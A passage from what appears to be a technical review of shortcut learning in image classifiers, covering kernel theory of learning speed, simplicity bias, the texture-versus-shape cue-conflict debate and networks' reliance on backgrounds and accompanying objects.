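That proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which extends the idea of learning speed from two cues to a whole network. For any two pictures, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one would change the network's output for the other. Two pictures of ducks on ponds might have a high value, because learning to label one also changes the output for the other. For the linear model above, the kernel is the sum of αᵢ²cᵢc′ᵢ over the cues, where c′ᵢ is the value of cue i in the other picture. Doubling a cue's amplitude therefore quadruples its contribution to the kernel.

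If one writes these numbers in a table for all pairs of training pictures, standard mathematics can break the table down into independent patterns, called eigenvectors (or eigenfunctions, when they cover all possible pictures). Each pattern assigns a value to every picture, for example positive for pictures with water and negative for pictures without it, and has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. With squared loss and step size η, the share of the error left along a pattern after time t is

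e^(−ηλt)

When training has removed 90% of the error along one pattern, it has removed about 21% along a pattern whose eigenvalue is a tenth as large. This relationship holds exactly for infinitely wide networks, in which the kernel stays fixed during training, and approximately for real ones.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the kernel to study shortcuts that arise because most training pictures belong to a few large groups, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They proved that, in a linear network, patterns that match large groups have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. They also found that, if pictures vary within each group, the large groups still have more influence after training.

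The more the pictures vary within groups, the less weight small groups get relative to large ones. Suppose two groups have 47.5% of the pictures each and two have 2.5% each, and the average pictures of the four groups have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The formula of Lim and colleagues gives each group a final weight of π / (σ² + π), where π is the group's share of the pictures and σ² is the variance within groups. With a variance of 1, a large group has a weight of 0.32 and a small one 0.024, a ratio of about 13. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. The sizes of the groups determine how predictive the background is, so this result is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which amplitude had no effect on the final weights.

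Some researchers have blamed shortcuts on the pressure to increase the margin between classes. The usual logarithmic loss creates this pressure because it continues to fall as the class scores move further apart, even after the network labels every training picture correctly. Lim and colleagues showed that a strong penalty on large outputs brings a linear network closer to the one that squared loss would produce, and that network still depends on the shortcut. The pressure for larger margins therefore can't be the only cause.

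Lim and colleagues' evidence from realistic pictures is weaker. They scored how well a set of labels matched the leading patterns of a ResNet-18, from 0 to 1. In Waterbirds, labels based on the shortcut scored higher than the true labels, but only by 0.018 ± 0.008 with squared loss and 0.015 ± 0.045 with the usual loss. They had also chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's own predictions, so those predictions would be expected to match the shortcut labels slightly better than the true ones (about 83% against 82%).

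A more informative test used pictures of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied mostly on colour. One pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied mostly on the animal, and its leading patterns matched the true labels better. A cue's availability therefore depends partly on the network, and earlier training can make the conceptual feature the easier one to learn.

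### Simple rules

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple rules before complex ones, or instead of them. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that this bias generally improves performance on new data, though it can also lead to shortcuts. A digit is simpler than a photograph of a vehicle, so the bias can explain Shah and colleagues' result even though the two cues were equally predictive.

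The source of the bias is less clear. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small downhill steps, may not be necessary for it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* describes work in which other training methods also favoured simple solutions, perhaps because far more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complex ones. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) points to the activation function. On images that joined a digit to an object, networks with ReLU relied mostly on the digit, but specially learned activation functions could steer a network towards either half. With enough training, though, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simple cue. Hermann and colleagues describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks, but this experiment suggests that its strength and direction depend on the nonlinear function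 used.

The original result may also have been overstated. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* returned to the digit-and-vehicle task, examined the most important components of what networks learned, and found that the networks responded to the vehicle half after all. Both results could be correct, because a network can contain information about a cue without using it to classify the image.

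Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network should switch to a more complex cue. They treat learning as finding the shortest message that contains both a rule and the corrections needed to recover the training labels. A more complex rule takes more bits to describe but needs fewer corrections. For example, correcting a rule that is right 80% of the time takes about 0.72 bits per picture, while correcting one that is right 90% of the time takes about 0.47. If the better rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter message only when there are more than about 4,000 pictures. On a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks switched cues in the order the theory predicts. More data does not always help, because a small training set can keep the network from learning an unreliable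 cue when that cue is the more complex one.

### How reliable the cue is early in training

If a network learns the easiest cue first, it might help to make that cue unreliable at the start. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with textures in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, where "precision" means what this report calls predictivity. In one experiment, small networks learned to name four shapes filled with four textures. After ordinary training with a highly predictive texture, a small convolutional network correctly classified 89.4% of test pictures where texture and shape were paired as in training, but 5.6% of those where they conflicted. When the network first trained on shapes with random textures, it classified 87.7% and 81.2% correctly. Training first on degraded pictures worked less well, because the texture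 still predicted the label.

The benefit was easily lost. Park and colleagues also laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. They then continued training on pictures whose texture predicted the label very reliably. The table shows average results on pictures whose texture belonged to the wrong class.

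| Texture predictivity in early training | Correct before further training | Labelled by texture before further training | Correct after one more pass | Labelled by texture after one more pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |

After 48 passes, every network labelled all the conflicting pictures by texture. A reliable shortcut in later training can therefore undo the effect of early training almost at once.

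Park and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the internal features of a frozen network. When the texture always matched the label in training, the probes were right on 28.2% of pictures whose texture conflicted with the label if the overlay was faint, and 7.8% if it was strong. When the texture matched the label only at chance level, they were right on 70.4% and 52.0%. Amplitude and predictivity both mattered, as in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues. But these artificial textures covered the whole picture, and shortcuts in ordinary photographs are rarely so uniform.

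### Architecture and learning rate

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained vision transformers, convolutional networks and fully connected networks on pictures that each had an added 4-by-4-pixel white square, whose position revealed the class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test pictures with the squares and did much worse without them. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. Higher learning rates, meaning larger training steps, also led to larger drops in accuracy, though the paper gives no figures for this trend.

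*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), a short follow-up, added cues based on brightness. It reports that convolutional networks at low learning rates were less likely to depend entirely on the shortcut. Transformers without positional encodings, the numbers that mark where each patch came from, almost completely ignored the real content of the pictures. These transformers would be unlikely to depend so heavily on a cue that is only a position, so the brightness cues may be responsible.

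These experiments are small, and the 2025 study's ranking of architectures may not hold elsewhere. That study used four collections of small, simple pictures and one kind of artificial cue that always matched the label. In a digit task by Park and colleagues, where a texture perfectly predicted the label during training, a small attention-based network classified 48.0% of conflicting pictures correctly, compared with only 3.2% for a small convolutional network.

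The finding on learning rates also conflicts with a broader study. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large learning rates made networks less dependent on shortcuts across several datasets, models and training methods. They attribute this to training pictures in which the shortcut indicates the wrong class. A network trained with a large learning rate misclassifies these pictures with high confidence, which produces a large loss and pushes the network strongly away from the shortcut. Suhail and Sethi's training sets contained no such pictures, because the white square's position always matched the class. A large learning rate might therefore help when the training data include some exceptions to the shortcut, and make things worse when there are none.

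## Texture, shape and colour: the cue-conflict experiment and its critics

Researchers painted the texture shortcuts described so far onto the training pictures, but networks trained on ordinary photographs might depend in the same way on natural textures, such as fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) with cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while the networks mostly answered "elephant". The experiment became the standard test of whether a network depends on texture or shape, but researchers now disagree about what it measured.

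### Putting one texture on another shape

Geirhos and colleagues made the pictures by neural style transfer, which uses a network already trained on photographs. Software passes two pictures through this network, one to supply the shape (a cat) and one to supply the texture (elephant skin). For the cat, it records the value of every learned feature at every position. For the elephant skin, it records only which features tend to be large together, averaged over all positions:

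G_ab = (1/N) Σ_i F_a(i) F_b(i)

Here F_a(i) is the value of feature a at position i, and N is the number of positions. The average records that dark creases occur with grey skin, but not where the creases are. The software then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its features at each position are close to the cat's and its averages are close to the elephant skin's.

The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. The animal pictures usually showed skin or fur, but those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object side by side. Geirhos and colleagues kept only source pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 cue-conflict pictures.

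Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which the researchers grouped into the same 16. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

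shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The formula ignores the many answers that match neither category. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own ResNet-50 on these pictures. It classified 11.7% of them by shape and 48.4% by texture, so the formula ignored about 40% of its answers.

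Geirhos and colleagues had also tried simpler pictures, and the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. But the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so the unfamiliar style could explain their errors just as well as a failure to use shape could. The researchers used cue-conflict pictures because they look more like photographs.

### Small patches and stylised training

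Other work had already shown that a network can do well on ImageNet without using whole objects. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 to classify a picture from small patches, ignoring how they are arranged. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, this network, BagNet, had the right label among its top five for 87.6% of pictures. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it matched the older AlexNet. Local detail is therefore enough to label most ImageNet photographs, though this doesn't prove that an ordinary ResNet-50 uses only that.

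To make texture useless as a cue, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the outlines of objects but replaced their textures. The table shows how often the correct label was among a network's top five predictions when the network was trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
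|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The BagNets lost far more accuracy than ResNet-50, so repainting had removed much of the local information. Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. A convolutional network can therefore learn to classify by shape when its training data favour shape. But the network trained on repainted pictures put the right label first for only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1% for the standard one.

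### The role of augmentation

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith looked for the source of the low shape bias in ordinary training. To check first whether shape is harder to learn than texture, they trained networks on pictures of large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks had to identify either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and training.

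Hermann and colleagues then varied augmentation, the random changes made to training pictures. The usual procedure cuts a random piece out of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A piece that small may show plenty of a dog's fur but not its outline. When they used only central crops, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

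Changing the appearance of the pictures also raised shape bias. In the table below, each network also has all the changes in the rows above it. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
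| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + changes applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Architecture mattered less. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with local attention, which combines nearby features according to their content, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of a matched ordinary network. A network trained without labels to match altered copies of the same picture had a shape bias of 37.0%, and one trained with labels and the same alterations had 40.4%, so the alterations seem to matter more than the training objective.

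A network with a low shape bias can still encode information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal features of frozen networks and found much more shape information in both ResNet-50 and AlexNet than the networks' answers reflected. From ResNet-50's last convolutional features, the probes identified the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 80.9%. For AlexNet, the figures were 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture.

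### Three objections to the pictures and the icons

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiment does not support its usual conclusion. They accept that networks gave texture answers to these pictures, but dispute that texture alone caused those answers.

One problem is that the transferred "texture" also includes colours, contours and parts of objects. In one picture, a boat with the texture of chairs contains recognisable pieces of chair. This is unsurprising, because style transfer matches the averages of learned features. Some of those features respond to small shapes, so matching them can reproduce the shapes.

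The texture also covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. An airplane with a clock texture appears against a sky full of clock parts, so a network that adds up evidence from every position will receive more evidence for "clock". This makes texture the more available cue, like the larger coloured circles in earlier experiments, and the network's answer may not reflect how it treats an ordinary photograph.

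The remaining objection is that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their study but did not repeat the cue-conflict test with names, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 95.9% and 22.1%.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

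Burgert and colleagues propose instead measuring feature reliance, which is how much accuracy falls when one kind of cue is suppressed. A network could depend heavily on a cue in ordinary photographs even if a more conspicuous cue overrides it when the two conflict.

They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to suppress global shape, and did the same with a 6-by-6 grid to suppress local shape. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while mostly preserving strong edges. They suppressed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

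Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. As in the original experiment, each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by noise. People could press an extra button to answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if its probabilities for all the ImageNet labels in the right category added up to more than 50%. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

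| Viewer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
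| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing. Retraining it with a modern recipe, which used much longer training and stronger augmentation, removed about half of that loss without changing the architecture. The vision transformer scored about the same as the retrained ResNet-50, so transformers don't automatically depend less on local detail. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, came closest to people on every measure except colour. Captions may have helped, but CLIP also learned from far more images and had over three times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

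The test pictures were easy, because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories, suppressing texture left a standard ResNet-50 with an average of 62% of its accuracy in a category, and suppressing local shape left it with 24%. Texture therefore mattered more in this harder test than in the easy one, perhaps because ImageNet has many similar breeds of dog. Local shape was still the more important cue in 88% of the categories. The exceptions included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, where the model relied unusually little on local shape.

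### Photographs, medical images and views from above

Burgert and colleagues applied the same method to five datasets from each of three fields. For everyday photographs of subjects such as pets and flowers, shuffling was again the most damaging change, while smoothing and removing colour had small effects.

Shuffling generally did less harm on medical images than on everyday photographs. Removing colour greatly lowered accuracy in most of the medical collections, which included skin lesions, blood cells and stained tissue, but not for chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Smoothing had a moderate effect on tissue and blood cells but little effect on skin and retinal images. It lowered accuracy in all five collections of aerial and satellite pictures, which makes sense for categories such as fields and housing because they form repeating patterns from above and have no single outline.

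These differences partly reflect earlier training. In the main comparison, the networks for everyday photographs were already trained on ImageNet, while the medical and aerial networks started from random weights. When Burgert and colleagues started the aerial networks from ImageNet weights too, smoothing and colour removal did less damage, in some cases by up to 20%. The general ranking changed little, so the type of image also matters.

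The texture of a field, like that of honeycomb, may be a conceptual feature rather than a shortcut. Suppressing a cue shows that a network depends on it, but not whether the cue will remain predictive with another camera or in another country.

### Separate cues and all 1,000 labels

Kim and colleagues also criticise the cue-conflict pictures, and they replaced the scoring method as well. They agree that shapes leak into the textures and add that the two cues are often unequal in strength. In one picture, elephant skin almost completely hides the shape of a keyboard, and in another, clock parts hide a bear. A network may classify the first picture as "elephant" only because the keyboard is unrecognisable.

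A separate problem is that the shape-bias formula does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. Suppose one network names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2%, while another names them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80% (8/10 and 80/100), although the second recognises each cue ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise mainly because a network becomes worse at recognising texture.

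Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, trained a ten-category network with a penalty intended to suppress texture. On cue-conflict pictures, its texture answers fell from 55.1% to 29.7%, while its shape answers rose from 19.1% to 29.8%. By the standard formula, which ignores answers that match neither cue, shape bias nearly doubled, from 26% to 50%. But the network failed to name the shape in 70% of the pictures, and more than half of the lost texture answers became answers that matched neither cue.

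Kim and colleagues also object to restricting the networks to the experiment's own categories. If a network's highest-scoring label is "rabbit", which is not on the list, and its second is "cat", which is, the scoring counts "cat" as its answer. When they allowed all ImageNet labels, the answers of the convolutional networks they tested matched the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%.

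Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It has 300 pictures for each of the ten shape-dominated and ten texture-dominated categories described earlier. To make a shape picture, software isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. For each cue the researchers then compute a sensitivity:

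sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the correct label)

A correct label scores the reciprocal of its rank among the network's guesses, so it scores 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Two networks with the same ratio of shape to texture can therefore have very different scores.

People found the new pictures much easier. They named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, compared with 78% and 42% for the cue-conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues also measured agreement between participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture on the new pictures, and 0.73 and 0.29 on the old ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people had to name both cues in each old picture but only one in each new picture, but the low score for the old textures still suggests that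 the original 95.9% partly reflects textures that people couldn't read.

The old and new scores disagree about which training methods help. All five networks below are versions of ResNet-50.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
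| The same, then ImageNet alone | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Training against strong hostile noise | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The modern recipe made no real difference to the use of shape by the old measure, but it produced the best recognition of both cues by the new one, which fits the improvement that Burgert and colleagues found. The last network, which was trained on pictures with small changes designed to cause errors, has by far the highest shape bias but recognises isolated shapes worse than the standard network does.

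REFINED-BIAS has its own weaknesses. The shape cues come from categories such as hourglass and the texture cues from others such as strawberry, so equal scores do not show which cue a network would use for a dog. A network might also score poorly because white lines on black are unfamiliar, which is the problem Geirhos and colleagues had with line drawings. When Kim and colleagues included categories without one dominant cue, they no longer found a statistically clear shift towards shape for any of the training methods they expected to produce one.

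### The dispute between the critics

Kim and colleagues argue that the suppression method used by Burgert and colleagues doesn't fully account for fine texture and still depends on a ratio. The first criticism is fair, because in a check by Burgert and colleagues the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail by two measures. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy after filtering therefore still had some texture to use. The second criticism is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues report a separate score for each cue. Each score is a ratio to the accuracy on unaltered pictures, but a loss in one cue can't mask a gain in another.

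Kim and colleagues also compared the two methods on networks whose training should, in their view, have increased the use of shape. REFINED-BIAS showed the expected shift, but the suppression method did not, even for networks trained on stylised pictures. This result supports REFINED-BIAS only if the expectation is correct, and such a test is supposed to help determine whether stylised training makes networks use shape more or merely makes them ignore some textures.

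Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of "texture". Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts as one even though each bottle has a shape. Kim and colleagues also define texture by repetition. Burgert and colleagues include repetition too, but they count the contours of parts as local shape, and their filter mainly suppresses fine detail. A zebra's stripes are a texture under the first two definitions, but they have strong edges, which a bilateral filter is designed to preserve. A network that used the stripes would do well on the filtered pictures and so appear not to rely on texture.

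Shuffling has a similar ambiguity. A 6-by-6 grid divides a 224-pixel picture into squares about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window, the size of BagNet's largest patches, fits inside a single square at only about 2% of its possible positions, so the shuffle breaks up nearly every feature of that size, whether a dog's eye or a stretch of coarse fur. A 9-pixel window fits at about 61% of positions, so fine texture mostly survives. The standard ResNet-50's fall to 28% is good evidence that it needs more than very fine texture, but it may still rely on patches of about 30 pixels, which is close to the original paper's sense of "local texture".

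### The edges that shuffling adds

Shuffling also creates straight lines where unrelated squares meet, so a network might fail because of these lines rather than because the object is in pieces. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying only the lines from a shuffled picture onto the original, leaving all the squares in place.

| Network | Grid | Accuracy kept with lines only | Accuracy kept after shuffling |
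|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 4 × 4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 × 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always did more harm than the lines alone, so the lines can explain much of the effect but not all of it. On the 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 lost 46 percentage points from the lines alone, about half of its total loss. For the modern ResNet-50 on the 4-by-4 grid, the lines alone caused most of the loss. The lines also interrupt real contours, so this test can't fully separate the two causes. Burgert and colleagues did not report the test for the 6-by-6 grid of their main experiment.

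The modern networks may also have had an advantage because many of their training recipes mask rectangles in the pictures or paste in rectangles from other pictures, so the networks have already seen sharp block edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities could affect their results. The improvement from 28% to 62% may therefore come partly from familiarity with blocks, as well as from a broader use of shape.

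### Conclusions that do not depend on the definition

Some findings hold whichever definition is used. A ResNet-50 with standard training depends more than people do on intact detail in small regions. When a texture from one category covers a shape from another, it also names the texture's category much more often than people do, although flaws in the pictures make the size of that gap uncertain. People and the network differ less clearly in how much they rely on whole outlines. People kept 97% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled large squares of the photographs, so they didn't need the whole outline for these images either.

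How much convolutional networks rely on local detail depends on their training. Geirhos and colleagues changed this reliance with repainted pictures, Hermann and colleagues changed it with augmentation, and Burgert and colleagues found large differences between two training recipes for the same architecture. The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture is therefore wrong, at least as a claim about architecture alone. The claim that ImageNet-trained networks don't depend on texture also goes too far. It requires a narrow definition of texture, and even then the standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy on easy pictures when only about half of the fine detail was removed.

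### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying more on shape makes networks robust, because noise or snow disturbs a surface more than an outline. Their ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures did better than the standard one on almost every distortion they tried, including noise and changes of contrast, but worse on blurred pictures. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together lowered the usual error score on ImageNet-C, the collection of damaged pictures, from 76.7 to 69.3. Neither network was trained on these distortions.

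This is good evidence that stylised training improves robustness, but it doesn't show that shape bias is the reason. Repainting also varies colours, contrast and fine detail, and exposure to that variety could help by itself. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chaithanya Mummadi and colleagues as evidence that stylisation may improve robustness independently of shape bias. They also cite a 2024 study by Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper, who found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

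Results from the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both collections and then again on ImageNet alone support the same conclusion. It was slightly more accurate than the standard network on ImageNet, and its score for locating objects in photographs rose from 70.7 to 75.1. Yet its cue-conflict shape bias was 23%, almost the same as the standard network's 22%. Its shape sensitivity rose from 0.56 to 0.68, so it may have used shape better in a way that the older shape-bias ratio does not measure.

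In the augmentation experiments, accuracy on sketches rose by 8.1 percentage points in total. Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 of those points, while raising shape bias only from 19.5% to 25.8%. The last two augmentation steps raised shape bias from 48.7% to 62.2%, but accuracy on sketches fell slightly. If shape bias were driving the improvement, those two steps should have helped at least as much as colour distortion.

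## Backgrounds and accompanying objects

Besides an object's texture and shape, a network can classify it using its surroundings, such as the rocks behind a coyote or the feeder beside a hummingbird. Camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, gave researchers an early way to measure this in real photographs, because all the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background.

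### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to identify 15 kinds of animal. They used 13,553 training pictures from ten cameras in the American Southwest. They tested the network on pictures from the same cameras on other days, and from nine new cameras in the same region. The table gives its error rates.

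| Input | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at the new cameras, although they filmed a similar mix of species. Cropping halved the difference, from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background was partly responsible. But cropping also made the animal larger in the image and did not remove differences in lighting, viewing angle and camera type, so the test does not isolate the effect of the background.

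Training on more pictures from the same cameras hardly improved accuracy at new cameras. With cropped pictures, accuracy was 80.6% when the network trained on a quarter of each camera's pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all. Locating animals at new cameras was less of a problem than naming them. For software that drew boxes around the animals, average precision (a score for how reliably the boxes match) fell only from about 77% to 71%.

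Beery and colleagues also gave a real example of the cows-and-camels problem. A commercial tagging service, Clarifai, labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. Researchers still use the camera-trap pictures; *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with photographs from the African savanna to test the effect of a change of continent.

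### Moving objects to other backgrounds

Researchers cut objects out of images and paste them onto other backgrounds to separate the effect of the background from the effects of lighting and viewpoint. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They made seven altered versions of this subset.

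Three versions keep only the background. One covers the object's bounding box with a black rectangle, one fills the box with repeated strips of the background, and one blacks out the object along its outline, which leaves its silhouette visible. A fourth version shows the object alone on black. The other three paste the object onto a background from another picture of the same category, a picture of a random category, or a picture of the next category on the list.

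Pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background, and these can cause errors by themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two pasted versions with each other:

background gap = accuracy with same-category backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

The table shows results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on the nine categories.

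| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only (box filled with strips) | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a same-category background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Guessing among nine categories would be right 11% of the time, so the network trained on them got a lot of information from the background alone. Pasting the object onto a new background from the same category lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by 13.9 points, and using a background from a random category lowered it by only 6.0 more. Pasting therefore did more damage than the wrong background, but without the same-category test a researcher would have attributed all 19.9 points to the background. Across all the networks tested, the gap between same-category and random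 backgrounds was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine categories. ImageNet's finer categories and larger number of pictures explained little of this difference, and Xiao and colleagues left its cause an open question.

Deliberately chosen backgrounds caused far more errors than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the available backgrounds made the network predict the background's category. This figure is a worst case over many attempts, but a few backgrounds misled the network on many different objects. One background, taken from an insect picture, made it classify 52% of the other objects as "insect".

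### Cues that are enough by themselves

Often the misleading cue is a particular object and not a whole scene. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call such a cue harmful if it triggers a category's label in a picture that doesn't contain the category. To find harmful cues in ImageNet, they started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small hostile changes, as Singla and Feizi had. They split its score for each category into parts:

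score(x) = constant + Σ_l α_l(x)

Each α_l measures one pattern of internal features that varies among the category's training pictures. For "hummingbird", one pattern is strong in pictures with a bird feeder. The software started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels to make one α_l as large as possible. If the result showed something other than the object, and the network still gave the category high confidence, the pattern was suspect. People inspected ten patterns for each category, along with the training pictures in which each pattern was strongest, and agreed on 322 harmful cues in 233 categories.

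Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks, including a ConvNeXt, gave the label "hummingbird" to photographs of feeders with no hummingbird, "freight car" to graffiti, and "koala" to eucalyptus plants.

A feeder is visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%. But feeders appear in no other category's training pictures, so whenever a feeder is present, "hummingbird" is the right answer. A cue can be missing from most pictures of a category and still become enough on its own for the classifier to give that category's label. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the test set has no pictures of empty feeders.

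Other harmful cues do cause errors in the ordinary test. Fireboats and fountains both appear with jets of water, but the jets are more common with fireboats in the training pictures, so networks label many fountains "fireboat".

Neuhaus and colleagues used these photographs to build a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 cues. They included only pictures that at least two of the four networks got wrong, so the set is useful for comparing networks but not for estimating how often they mistake an average feeder for a hummingbird.

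### Small objects and objects in the corner

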